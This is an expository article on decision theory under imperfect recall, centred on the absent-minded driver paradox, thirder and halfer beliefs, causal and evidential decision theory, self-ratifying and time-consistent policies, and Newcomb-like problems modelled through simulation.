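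The policy that is best in advance always ratifies itself, but worse policies can too, so the converse of the theorem is false. A worse policy can ratify itself if it is better than all nearby policies, like choosing the worse café in the example of the two friends. It can also do so without being a local maximum, if the slope of the expected payoff is zero there. For example, suppose an agent wins a prize only if she takes an unusual act twice in one run. Raising the act's probability from 0 to ε increases her expected payoff only in proportion to ε², so the slope at 0 is 0. A policy of never taking the act can therefore ratify itself, even though any small increase in the probability would help.

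The converse does hold in some simpler problems. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer shows that in "additive" games, where the payoffs from an agent's separate decisions add up, a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her ex ante expected payoff, while a halfer sometimes does not. The geometry helps to explain why. When payoffs add up and no decision affects the others, V is a tilted plane with no smaller hills or level patches below the top, so an agent who can find no upward slope is already at the top.

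### The companion result for evidential agents

In a comment on Taylor's post, Oesterheld argues that agents who combine EDT with halfer beliefs also endorse a policy that is best in advance. He and Conitzer developed the result in *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* (2022), and Tewolde and colleagues prove it again.

The proof needs no calculus. Suppose the agent is in information set o and considers an act, which may be a mixture. As an evidential agent, she expects to do the same on every visit to o, so she evaluates the policy that takes this act throughout o and matches her current policy elsewhere.

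1. For each history that passes through o, she takes the history's probability under the new policy and divides it by the probability of reaching o at all. She splits the result equally among the history's visits to o.
2. Every visit in a history leads to the same final outcome. When she adds up expected utility over the visits, the equal shares combine again into the probability of the whole history.
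3. The probability of reaching o at least once does not depend on what she does in o, since she has to reach it before she can act there. Dividing by this probability therefore does not affect which act comes out best.
4. Histories that never pass through o contribute the same amount whatever she does in o. Adding them back doesn't change the ranking either, and it turns the sum into the ex ante expected utility of the new policy.

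The agent thus ranks her options at o just as she would have ranked them in advance, with the rest of the policy held fixed. The driver has only one information set and is certain to reach it. When he considers continuing with probability q, his expected payoff is 4q(1 − q) + q², the same as in the bar. He chooses q = 2/3 and values his situation at 4/3. A thirder who follows CDT also keeps to 2/3 but values the situation at 8/5.

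This agent must also compare mixtures, which the causal agent can ignore. If the driver's policy is always to continue, the only other pure act is exiting, which he expects to give him 0 instead of 1. He finds the improvement only when he considers a mixture, continuing with probability 2/3 at both intersections.

With several information sets, passing this version of the test no longer guarantees that a policy is the best one, because the agent changes her behaviour at only one set at a time. Tewolde and colleagues note that the policies that pass are the Nash equilibria of a game with one player for each information set, each receiving the agent's utility. The evidential test is still harder to pass than the causal one. If no change at an information set raises ex ante utility, no small change there does either, so by the proof by slopes the policy also passes the causal test with thirder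 beliefs. The two tests are equivalent without absentmindedness, but with it a policy can pass the causal test and fail the evidential one.

Another commenter on Taylor's post questioned whether the halfer beliefs make any difference here, because the agent splits up the probability of each history and then adds the parts back together. Oesterheld replied that the only point of this step was to obtain a version of EDT with beliefs about where one is, and that he thought it made no sense purely mathematically. The proof shows that EDT and halfer beliefs are compatible, but it gives little independent support to halfer beliefs, since an agent who skipped them and ranked policies in advance would act the same way.

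Oesterheld also notes that his proof assumes the agent treats her choice as evidence only about her choices on other visits to the same information set. But two situations may look different to her and still be so alike in structure that her choice in one is evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer has shown that the result fails when an evidential agent takes such connections into account.

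### What the theorem depends on

The causal version of the theorem depends on thirder beliefs. At p = 2/3, a halfer driver gives the first intersection probability 2/3 instead of the thirder's 3/5. Each act is still worth the same at each intersection, so if he changes only his present act, he expects 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 from continuing and 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 from exiting. He would therefore rather continue for certain. This happens because the slope of V counts every visit in full, whereas a halfer divides a history's weight among its visits and so gives too little weight to the second intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein mention this failure when they introduce their modified approach.

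Thirder beliefs alone are not enough, because the agent must also hold her other acts fixed. Suppose the driver is a thirder at p = 2/3 but thinks that whatever probability q he now chooses will apply at both intersections. At the first, his prospects are V(q), just as they were in the bar. At the second, they are 4 − 3q. Weighting the two by frequency gives

V(q) + 2/3 × (4 − 3q).

The first term alone is highest at q = 2/3, but the second term falls as q rises, so the sum is highest at q = 1/3. The driver counts his act at the second intersection twice, once as a consequence of his policy at the first and once when he imagines he is already at the second. The causal agent avoids this double counting by evaluating only one act at each decision point, and the evidential halfer avoids it by dividing each history's weight by the number of visits.

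The proof also requires that the agent can make small changes to her policy. For the driver without a coin, always continuing is the best policy in advance, yet it fails the test. The slope of V at p = 1 is negative, so a small chance of exiting would help, but he can't randomize. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the pure version of the paradox.

A less visible assumption is that the information sets must divide the decision points into separate groups. If an agent at one point thinks she might be at another, then at the other point she must also think she might be at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver for whom this is false, because he would know where he was at the first intersection but at the second would not know which one he had reached. *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* (Board, 2003) studies variants of the problem without this assumption. It gives a counterexample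 in which a policy that is best at the planning stage is not optimal at the action stage, and it shows that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver illustrates how the theorem fails. He can follow one rule at the first intersection, which he recognises, and another whenever he is unsure. The best plan is to continue at the first intersection and exit when unsure, which takes him home every time for a payoff of 4. Under this plan, he visits both intersections in every run. If he ignores that he would have recognised the first one, he gives each probability 1/2 when he comes to the second. Exiting then seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. Continuing seems to be worth 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 1 = 2.5, because he expects to get home later if this is the first intersection, so he wants to abandon the best plan.

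In the proof, the agent spreads her belief over the same decision points at which her probabilities apply. This driver assigns some belief to the first intersection, where the rule he is reconsidering never applies. He could correct this mistake by inferring from his own uncertainty that he is at the second intersection. The theorem holds for agents whose beliefs already reflect such inferences, however much else they forget.

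### Newcomb's problem as a problem of forgetting

The theorem also applies to agents who have forgotten nothing in the ordinary sense. In Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A powerful predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. CDT ordinarily recommends taking both, since she can no longer affect the contents and taking both gets her $1,000 more either way. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, which she would also choose if she could commit herself before the prediction.

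Taylor applies the theorem to this problem by assuming that the predictor runs a copy of the agent to find out what she will do. The copy sees the same boxes and follows the same policy. A path through the decision tree therefore visits one information set twice, first in the simulation and then in front of the real boxes, so the agent is in the same position as the absent-minded driver. Taylor notes that the same method covers counterfactual mugging and a version of this problem in which both boxes are transparent.

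In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work out the agent's reasoning. She assigns probability 1/2 to being the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500. Under CDT, as under EDT, she should now take one box, because her choice might cause the prediction.

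This reasoning assumes that an agent who turns out to be the simulation cares about the money the real agent gets. A decision tree builds in this assumption, because each path ends in a single utility that applies to every visit along it. A simulated agent who cared only about what happened to her inside the simulation would have no such reason to leave the $1,000.

When the predictor is less reliable, it matters how the agent assigns probabilities to the situations she might be in. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It first tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes only one box. As in the Sleeping Beauty problem, the agent might be in any of three situations: the real choice after heads, the real choice after tails or the simulation after tails.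 A thirder gives the simulation probability 1/3, and a halfer gives it 1/4.

With $1,000 in the transparent box, a CDT agent takes one box under either belief. Suppose instead that that box holds $400,000. Before the prediction, the agent would expect $750,000 from taking one box and $650,000 from taking both, so taking one box is the best policy in advance. A thirder expects to gain 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $66,667, by taking one box, so she follows that policy. A halfer who follows CDT expects to lose $50,000 by taking one box, so she takes both. The thirder's expected gain is the ex ante difference of $100,000 divided by 1.5, the expected number of times she chooses, as the theorem implies.

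### Predictors that do not run a copy

A predictor might work from a psychological profile without simulating anyone, and a twin contains no copy of her sibling. Cooper and colleagues ask how far the theorem extends to such cases. They let other parts of the world, which they call dependants, choose acts with probabilities that depend in some fixed way on the agent's policy. They then look for beliefs that a CDT agent could hold about where she is that would lead her to endorse the policy that is best in advance.

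Their main example is a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate. Theodora decides twice, with a drug to erase her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only Dorothea cooperates she gets 0, and if only Theodora does, Dorothea gets 5. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

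F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This formula describes a twin who tends to follow Dorothea but is more indecisive. Theodora would behave the same way if she simulated Dorothea three times, then took the more frequent act with probability 5/6 and the other with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as if six of her seven decisions took place in Theodora's simulations, three on each occasion. Once she assigns probability 6/7 to being in a simulation, the problem has the form that Piccione and Rubinstein studied, and the theorem applies.

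Dorothea's ex ante expected utility is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which is highest at about p = 0.88, where it is about 2.19. That policy ratifies itself, as it must. So does never cooperating, which has an expected utility of about 2.08, and so does cooperating with probability 0.36, which has an expected utility of about 1.68. The last of these is the worst policy she could choose, but it ratifies itself because the slope of expected utility is zero at this minimum, as it is at the maximum.

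Cooper and colleagues then show that a fixed number of simulations can produce a dependant's behaviour exactly when the dependant's probabilities are polynomials in the agent's probabilities that can be written with no negative coefficients. The same policies pass whichever simulation model we use, and they always include the policy that is best in advance.

If the dependence is continuous but not of this form, simulations can approximate it as closely as we like. Some sequence of self-ratifying policies for the approximate problems then approaches the set of policies that are best in advance for the real problem. This is a weaker result, and Cooper and colleagues observe that many other policies are also limits of such sequences if the approximations are odd enough.

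They obtain a stronger result when the dependence is differentiable, so that a small change in the agent's policy affects each dependant at a definite rate. Their rule for forming beliefs, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", multiplies the thirder weight of each decision point by a number that reflects how strongly the dependant who acts there responds to the agent's policy. It also specifies how the agent's act would translate into the dependant's act. With these beliefs, as in the original theorem, a policy passes the CDT test exactly when no small shift of probability would raise ex ante utility at a positive rate, so every policy that is best in advance passes.

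In a second version of the example, Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her act at random one time in five, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora now cooperates on each occasion with a probability equal to the square root of Dorothea's. No fixed number of simulations can reproduce a square root, but the new rule still applies. The best policy in advance is to always cooperate. One suitable choice of weights gives Dorothea a 1/6 probability of being herself, where cooperating loses her 2, and a 5/6 probability of being Theodora, where it gains her 0.6 on average. The expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, which is positive, so the policy ratifies itself.

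These beliefs have a weaker justification than those of an agent who knows that a predictor runs copies of her, since that agent can count the copies. In the general case, the rule selects weights that reproduce the slope of ex ante utility, and infinitely many sets of weights do this. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does, whether or not it is a literal simulation. But Dorothea's twin doesn't behave exactly as she does, so the suggestion is less plausible for her. The theorem shows only that a CDT agent could have beliefs that support the best policy, not that she should have them.

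In some problems, no suitable beliefs exist. If an arbitrarily small change in the agent's policy can make a dependant's behaviour jump, V may have no slope at the best policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, the only policy that is best in advance fails the CDT test under every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. First, the agent must give some probability to being an exact copy of herself if such a copy may exist, and must think that her act makes the copy more likely to act the same way. Second, she must give no probability to situations that never occur under her policy. Cooper and colleagues also show that their positive results require each dependant, once its probabilities are fixed, to draw its acts independently on different occasions.

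In these results, "best in advance" is also an evidential standard. Cooper and colleagues judge a policy by what the agent would expect on learning that she follows it, including what this indicates about the predictor. A causal agent who made her plan after the predictor had read her DNA at birth would still decide to take both boxes, because her plan could not affect a prediction already made. The theorem for Newcomb-like problems therefore reconciles CDT at the moment of action with EDT at the moment of planning.

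Taylor says it is not clear how to extend her analysis to a harder case, in which the agent simulates the predictor. If the agent works out the prediction before she acts, her choice and the prediction may each depend on the other. Taylor's proof assumes a clear boundary between the agent and the world, so that every place where the agent's policy operates is a separate visit in the tree. Cooper and colleagues do not need copies, but they still take as given how the predictor's behaviour depends on the agent's policy.

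## How the answer depends on the deviation and the beliefs

The causal version of the theorem assumes the agent has thirder beliefs and considers changing a single act. But "no reason to depart" can also mean that she has no reason to adopt a different rule, and she may form her beliefs in another way. For the absent-minded driver, these differences change which policy is self-ratifying, and some of the resulting policies are worse for him than others.

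### One road, several answers

Let p be the probability of continuing under the policy the driver believes he follows, and q the alternative he is considering. The ex ante expected utility of a policy is still V(p) = 4p − 3p². If he has thirder beliefs and can change only his present act, the only self-ratifying policy is p = 2/3, with expected utility 4/3.

Suppose instead that he considers a new rule for the rest of the drive. Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy "time consistent" if, at every information set it reaches, no other policy for the remainder of the problem has a higher expected utility. The driver keeps the thirder beliefs that fit his old policy, since that policy brought him here, but he expects to continue with probability q both now and at any later intersection. With prospects of V(q) at the first intersection and 4 − 3q at the second, as before, his expected utility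 is

[V(q) + p(4 − 3q)] / (1 + p).

This is highest at q = (4 − 3p)/6. For p = 2/3, the best q is 1/3, the same choice made by the thirder who counted one act twice. A policy is self-ratifying here only if the best q equals p, so 6p = 4 − 3p and p = 4/9. The driver then exits with probability 5/9 at each intersection, and his ex ante expected utility is 32/27, or about 1.185. Piccione and Rubinstein describe this policy in one passage of their reply as continuing with probability 5/9, but the calculation gives 5/9 as the probability of exiting.

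A halfer gives the first intersection probability 1 − p/2 and the second p/2. If he changes only his present act, exiting is worth 4 × p/2 = 2p, and continuing is worth

(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) + p/2 = 4 − 4.5p + 1.5p².

For the halfer, continuing and exiting have equal expected utility when 3p² − 13p + 8 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is p = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743, which has an ex ante expected utility of about 1.316. If the halfer instead considers a new rule for the rest of the drive, the only self-ratifying policy is p = 1/2. In both cases he continues more often than a thirder would, because he assigns a lower probability to being at the second intersection, where exiting is better.

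In these calculations, the driver's beliefs about where he is stay fixed while he compares his options. An evidential agent cannot keep them fixed. If continuing with probability q now indicates that he does the same at every intersection, it also indicates how likely he was to get past the first one, so he has to recompute his beliefs for each q. As a thirder, he then maximises

[V(q) + q(4 − 3q)] / (1 + q) = (8q − 6q²) / (1 + q).

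The maximum is at q = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.528, where V is about 1.275. By the companion result for evidential agents, a halfer who recomputes his beliefs in this way maximises V itself and chooses 2/3.

| What the driver considers changing | His beliefs about where he is | Policy that passes (p) | Ex ante expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| His present act | Thirder, from the current policy | 2/3 | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 |
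| His present act | Halfer, from the current policy | about 0.743 | about 1.316 |
| His rule from now on | Thirder, from the current policy | 4/9 | 32/27 ≈ 1.185 |
| His rule from now on | Halfer, from the current policy | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| His rule everywhere | Thirder, recomputed for each rule | about 0.528 | about 1.275 |
| His rule everywhere | Halfer, recomputed for each rule | 2/3 | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 |

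The thirder who recomputes his beliefs errs by maximizing his payoff per intersection, when he collects that payoff only once per drive. His numerator, 8q − 6q², is exactly 2V(q), because every drive with a nonzero payoff passes both intersections and so counts twice. He then divides by 1 + q, the average number of intersections he visits, so he can raise the ratio by choosing a policy under which he sees fewer of them. Over a hundred drives, the policy of 0.528 gives him about 6 fewer units of utility than 2/3 does, and the time-consistent policy gives him about 15 fewer.

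Time inconsistency can arise without randomising. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which an agent chooses left or right twice at the same information set, then once more at a point she can recognise. Three lefts pay 1. Left, then right, then right at the final choice pays 3, and everything else pays 0. Always going left is the best policy in advance, even if she may randomise. When she reaches the repeated choice, she thinks she is equally likely to be there for the first or the second time, so switching to right from now on seems to be worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. If she can change only her present act, she has no reason to switch, because her policy would still have her go left at the end, for a payoff of 0.

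### Which coin to toss

A driver can carry out a mixed policy by tossing a biased coin at each intersection. *Lost memories and useless coins* (Schwarz 2015) examines the driver's choice of coin under each combination of halfer or thirder beliefs with causal or evidential decision theory, and finds a different solution for each. The solutions can differ even when the recommended coin is the same. An evidential halfer strictly prefers the coin that has him continue with probability 2/3. A causal thirder who expects to use that coin values every coin at 8/5, so he has no reason to prefer it.

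An earlier draft by Schwarz, *The Absentminded Driver* (2008), turned this indifference into an objection. The causal thirder is content with the 2/3 coin only if he is sure that he uses it at any intersection he reaches. But then every coin is equally good, and he should know that he would find them equally good at any intersection. It is therefore unclear how he can be sure which one he uses. A note in the 2015 paper gives a partial answer, which is that the driver needn't be certain of any particular coin. His state of mind is stable as long as his expected probability of continuing is 2/3. If it were lower, continuing would look better, which would make him more confident of continuing, and the reverse would happen if it were higher.

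Halfer beliefs raise a different difficulty. Suppose a halfer tosses a fair coin at each intersection to decide whether to continue. He gives probability 1/2 to being at the first intersection and exiting there, and 1/4 to being at the first intersection and continuing. Given that he is at the first intersection, his probability of continuing is therefore 1/4 ÷ 3/4 = 1/3, although the coin is fair and he has not yet tossed it. In general, if the coin makes him continue with chance q, his probability of continuing, given that he is at the first intersection, is only q/(2 − q).

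This strange belief brings the evidential halfer back to the plan he made in the bar. Continuing at the first intersection is worth 4 − 3q, so that intersection contributes (1 − q/2) × q/(2 − q) × (4 − 3q), or q(4 − 3q)/2. The second intersection contributes the same amount, so the total is V(q). If he instead used the coin's actual chance q at the first intersection, the total would be highest at q ≈ 0.577. Schwarz concluded in the draft that the driver's paradox is a problem only for thirders, since an evidential halfer gives every coin the same value on the road as in the bar.

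In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz simplifies the payoffs to 1 for getting home and 0 otherwise, and finds that no coin is stable for a causal halfer. Whichever coin the driver expects to toss, he would do better either to exit for certain or to continue for certain. The same is true with the usual payoffs. At p = 0.743, exiting and continuing each seem to be worth about 1.485, but tossing the coin seems to be worth only 1.316. The driver therefore prefers either act to the coin, yet once he settles on one act, he prefers the other. The answer of 0.743 holds only if he values a coin toss at the average of what its results are worth, which is natural for a thirder but not for a halfer who relies on his own conditional beliefs as they stand.

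### Whether the driver controls his other act

Aumann and colleagues accept only the one-act deviation. As Piccione and Rubinstein report the argument, the driver can coordinate his two acts only before he sets out, and once he is at one intersection he cannot control what he does at the other.

Piccione and Rubinstein's critics had ridiculed control over other acts as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is just as mysterious for a driver to regard a change of mind as a single event that won't affect what he does when he faces identical circumstances again.

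This is a good reason to doubt that one-act deviations are the only ones worth considering, but it does not support the time-consistent answer of 4/9. If the driver's choice now is evidence about the next intersection, it is also evidence about the previous one, so his belief about where he is must change with his choice. Schwarz (2015) reads Piccione and Rubinstein as implicitly using evidential decision theory when they apply the new rule at both intersections, and he faults them for leaving the probability of being at the first intersection unchanged. The corrected formula, (8q − 6q²)/(1 + q), appears in an appendix by Rabinowicz.

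Fixed beliefs are correct on another reading. Suppose a driver has followed his old policy until now, unexpectedly gets one chance to rewrite it, and will then follow the new rule for the rest of the journey. The old policy determines how likely he is to have passed an exit, and the new one determines what happens next. This driver should switch from 2/3 to 1/3, but only if the chance is unexpected and he can bind himself to the new rule. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that an agent who knows she can revise her plan again later would be naive to count on keeping to it.

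The driver's forgetfulness makes it even harder to keep to a new rule, because the resolution would have to hold after the driver had forgotten making it.

Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, thinks much of this argument rests on the mistaken assumption that there is one true way to model how an agent with imperfect recall perceives her situation. He considers Gilboa's argument essentially the same as that of Aumann and colleagues. He also describes an approach that leads to 4/9, in which the agent expects that on all later occasions she will follow whatever policy she picks now. Piccione and Rubinstein agree with him, and think theorists can clarify the logic of each way of reasoning about the driver but cannot say definitively which is right.

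Lipman's point is persuasive about models, since the same tree can represent either a team of agents with fixed orders or a person who can make resolutions. It is less helpful to a driver who has to choose a policy, because the policies in the table give him different payoffs on the same road. Even Piccione and Rubinstein, who have no firm view about how to resolve the paradox, call commitment to the ex ante optimal policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

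### Changing plans where the old plan is silent

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, proposes a kind of deviation between changing one act and changing everything from now on, based on what a later self could know about a change of plan. When the agent reconsiders at an information set, she may change her act there and at any information set that her original plan would never have reached. Everywhere else she expects to follow the plan. A policy is "constrained time consistent" if no such revision has a higher expected utility at any information set the policy reaches.

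One of his examples shows the reason for this restriction. The agent sees a signal, which is equally likely to be left or right, and can then stop and take 2. If she goes on, she forgets the signal and must choose left or right. Matching a left signal pays 5, matching a right signal pays 6, and a mismatch pays 0. Her best plan is to stop after a left signal and to go on and choose right after a right signal, for an average payoff of 4.

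Suppose the signal is left. If the agent could revise her whole plan, she would go on and choose left, for a payoff of 5 instead of 2, so the best plan is not time consistent. Battigalli finds this hard to make sense of because, when she makes the final choice, she will have no sign that she departed from the plan. She will conclude that the signal was right, choose right and get 0. To depart successfully, she would need a way to tell her later self about the change, and if she had one, the tree should include it. Under his test, she has no reason to depart.

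However, if the agent reaches an information set that she could never have reached by following her plan, she can tell that she has departed from it, so she can expect to respond sensibly. The foolish plan to take 1 and leave the door shut ratifies itself, but it fails Battigalli's test of constrained time consistency, which lets the agent consider opening the door and taking the 10 together. Battigalli proves that a policy passes this test exactly when it ratifies itself and would still do so whatever it prescribed at information sets it never reaches. Every policy that is best in advance passes the test.

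The test does not change the driver's answer of 2/3, because he has only one information set, which he always reaches, and Battigalli adopts the one-act treatment of repeated visits.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept Battigalli's concept for teams whose members cannot communicate well, but they deny that losing information always means losing the ability to pass on an order. They imagine an officer in the field who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send a message to open fire. Similarly, someone may forget a long report and remember the conclusion she drew from it. Battigalli insists that the tree should show any such message, which is a fair answer, since an agent who remembers whether she decided on left or right can tell those cases apart. But this answer settles what the tree means, and Piccione and Rubinstein's original complaint was that the usual model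 leaves this open. Battigalli also grants that his test assumes the agent remembers her initial plan and can rely on her later self to interpret a surprise correctly. Such reliance is more natural within one person than between two members of a team.

For some kinds of forgetting, the broader deviation gives the better test. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a policy is time consistent exactly when it is best in advance, provided that there is no absentmindedness and, roughly, that the agent never loses information about the moves of chance. This holds even if she forgets her own acts. Suppose she must make two matching choices but forgets the first before she makes the second. She can escape a poor matching pair by planning to change both choices. Battigalli notes that under his test she can remain stuck with the poor pair.

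### A program that asks for confirmation

Piccione and Rubinstein devised a test that makes a change of policy concrete. At each intersection, the driver runs a program that takes the three payoffs as input, returns a lottery between exiting and continuing, and prompts him to confirm. If he types Y, he carries out the result. If he types N, he erases the program and replaces it with one that automatically continues with a stated probability p* at this and any later intersection. Intuitively, if the program is rational, he should type Y whatever p* is.

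The best policy in advance can fail this test. Suppose that the program has the driver continue with probability 2/3, and that he believes he typed Y at any earlier intersection. Typing Y is then worth the usual 8/5. Typing N is worth

3/5 × (4p* − 3p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p*),

which exceeds 8/5 for every p* strictly between 0 and 2/3. If p* = 1/3, for example, typing N seems to be worth 9/5. But a driver who reasons in this way types N at the first intersection he comes to, and so drives the whole road with p = 1/3, for an average payoff of 1 instead of 4/3.

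Only a program that returns 4/9 passes for every value of p*, because p* has the same role here as the new rule in the definition of time consistency. Piccione and Rubinstein do not think this result favors 4/9, since it is easy to find a test that this policy fails. The one-act test is an example. At p = 4/9, a thirder values continuing now at 28/13 and exiting now at 16/13, so he would rather continue with certainty.

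The test depends heavily on the driver's belief that he typed Y before. If he is the sort of driver who types N at this offer, he would have typed N at the first intersection, and the old program would be gone by the second, so the question would not appear there. Seeing the question would then show him that he is at the first intersection, where typing N is worth V(p*), which is never more than 4/3. Only a driver who thinks he typed Y earlier and is about to type N now would be tempted by the offer. Such a driver is conceivable, but he must be about to type N without having expected to.

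Halpern, in another contribution to the 1997 symposium, uses a similar inference in his own test. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, an agent who reviews her policy at an information set assumes that she is there for the first time. The driver is then certain that he is at the first intersection, so his expected payoff is V(q) and he keeps to 2/3. Halpern proves that, under this assumption, a policy is time consistent exactly when it is best in advance, for a class of problems that includes the driver's.

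Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption hard to justify. If the driver wants to change his plan, he may infer that this is his first opportunity, because he would already have taken an earlier one. But if he is content with the plan, he would have been equally content at the first intersection, so he cannot rule out that he is now at the second. The inference is sound for a driver who is about to change his policy, which is why it removes the reason to accept the offer in the program test. But it fails for a driver who keeps his policy, as the driver who passes Halpern's test does.

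### What the driver learns when he sees an exit

The original puzzle assumed that the driver learns nothing by reaching an intersection and so has no reason to reconsider. Some philosophers reject this premise. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz (2003) holds that the driver does learn that his circumstances have changed, even though he expected the change all along. He may already have carried out part of the policy that lay wholly ahead of him in the bar. Rabinowicz concludes that the new evaluation poses no serious problem of inconsistency, and that the driver only appears to be in danger of abandoning his policy.

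Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, offer two ways to dissolve the puzzle. In one, the driver's uncertainty before he sets out is about whether he will be absent-minded at neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both. If he is absent-minded at an exit, he drives past it without noticing. Planning to leave at an exit therefore takes him home only if he misses the first exit and notices the second. If r is the probability of this and s is the probability that he misses both, planning to leave is worth 4r + s, and planning to continue is worth 1.

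When the driver notices an exit, he knows he hasn't missed both. This doesn't change his preference, because if he misses both he ends up at the motel whatever he planned. For example, if r is 0.3 and s is 0.1, leaving is worth 1.3 in advance and 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.33, once he sees an exit. Continuing is worth 1 each time. His acts don't affect which possibility is true, so the case fits Savage's theory, and his plan is consistent over time. But Milano and Perea acknowledge that they have reformulated the problem, since the original driver notices every exit and forgets it afterwards.

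Their other proposal keeps the original story and adds a clock that the driver cannot see. There are three possible drives, ending in the disastrous area, at home or at the motel, and each has two periods. Before he sees an exit, he gives the two periods of each drive equal probability. When he sees one, he can rule out the second period of the drive that ends in the disastrous area, because he would already have left at the first exit. Ordinary conditioning on this yields thirder beliefs, with probability 1/(1 + p) for the first intersection. He then chooses the probability of continuing that maximises his expected utility given what he has learned, which is about 0.53. Milano and Perea accept that this differs from 2/3, but regard the difference as a proper response to new evidence. They support their updating rule with an argument about bets.

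They also show how halfer beliefs would arise in this model. Instead of conditioning, the driver could move the probability of the eliminated period to the most similar remaining period, the first one of the same drive. His best policy would then be 2/3 again. They reject this way of updating because they think it leaves him open to inconsistent betting.

The model explains clearly how a driver who was certain to reach an exit can still learn something when he sees one, but it is less convincing as a guide to action. A randomly chosen period contains an exit with probability (1 + p)/2, so his evidence is more likely under some policies than others. If he maximises expected utility conditional on seeing an exit, he favours policies that make seeing one less likely, because of the same division by 1 + p that misled the evidential thirder.

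Milano and Perea recognise the tension in the case of commitment. A driver who commits to 2/3 while in the bar will regret it at an exit, but committing to 0.53 looks irrational in the bar. They argue that he cannot simply defer to his later self, because that self does not know which exit he is at. They advise choosing 2/3 if he must fix his policy before leaving and cannot change it, and 0.53 if he decides on the road. If two drivers follow this advice on the same road with the same payoffs, the one who is free to decide at each exit earns less on average.

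## Worse policies that also ratify themselves, and how hard they are to avoid

If the absent-minded driver has thirder beliefs and considers changing only his present act, he has only one self-ratifying policy, and it is also the best he could choose in advance. Other forgetful agents have several self-ratifying policies, some much worse than the best one. An agent who follows one of these worse policies can't discover that a better one exists by reconsidering one act at a time.

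### Two choices that must match

In Example 3 of Piccione and Rubinstein, the agent chooses left or right, forgets her choice, and then chooses again. Going right both times is best, but going left both times also ratifies itself. *Imperfect-Recall Games* contains a problem with the same structure, in which the payoff is 2 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice and 0 for one of each.

Suppose the agent's policy is to go left twice. At the first choice she expects to go left later, so switching to right would get her 0 instead of 1. At the second choice she believes she went left earlier, so switching would again get her 0. She would gain by changing both choices, but at each one she takes the other as given.

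A third policy, going right with probability 1/3 each time, also ratifies itself. Right is then worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 and left is worth 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, so she has no reason to prefer either. Her expected utility is 2/3, less than either pure policy would give her.

A self-ratifying policy can leave her any amount worse off than the best policy. If going right twice paid a million, going left twice would still ratify itself, because changing just one of the two moves would still produce a mismatch.

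If the agent could remember her first choice, she would avoid the problem, because she would face separate decisions after going left and after going right. She could see that going right again after a first right is worth 2, and work backwards to conclude that she should start by going right. Under perfect recall, a policy is optimal if the agent could not do better at any information set by changing only what she does there. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the "no single improvement" property. The condition must hold even at information sets she never reaches, so the foolish plan behind the unopened door is not a counterexample.

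When the agent forgets her first choice, however, the two later decisions merge into one information set. She always reaches this set, so stricter conditions on unreached sets don't exclude the bad policy, and going left is the correct response to what she believes she did before. Allowing for small mistakes doesn't exclude the policy either. If she goes right by mistake one time in a hundred at the other choice, going left now still has an expected payoff of 0.99, and going right only 0.02. Going left twice is therefore a multiselves perfect equilibrium, the strictest of the four kinds that Lambert and colleagues define. It also passes the evidential test, since there is no absentmindedness.

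### Two gates in an unknown order

The agent who goes left twice could leave that policy by reconsidering her whole plan at her first choice, as in the test of time consistency. But Piccione and Rubinstein's proof that this test finds the best policy assumes that the agent doesn't lose information about the moves of chance. Their Example 6 shows how the test can fail when that assumption doesn't hold.

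We can picture the example as a walk past a red gate and a green gate, in an order set by a fair coin flip. At each gate the agent can stop or go on. She sees the gate's colour but can't remember whether she has already passed the other one. For illustration, suppose that stopping at the first gate is worth 3, stopping at the second is worth 0, and passing both is worth 2.

Her best policy is to stop at either colour, because she then always stops at the first gate and gets 3. But suppose her policy is to go on at both, for a payoff of 2. When she reaches the red gate, she thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Stopping there is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 she gets by going on at both. Going on now and stopping at the green gate if it is still ahead is worth only ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. The same reasoning applies at the green gate, so she has no reason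 to change her policy at either one.

Her policy of going on makes stopping unattractive, because it means she may already have passed a gate. If she always stopped at the first gate, she would never reach a second one, and she could stop without risk. But no decision about the rest of the walk can change whether she has already passed a gate, so she would have to change her policy before setting out.

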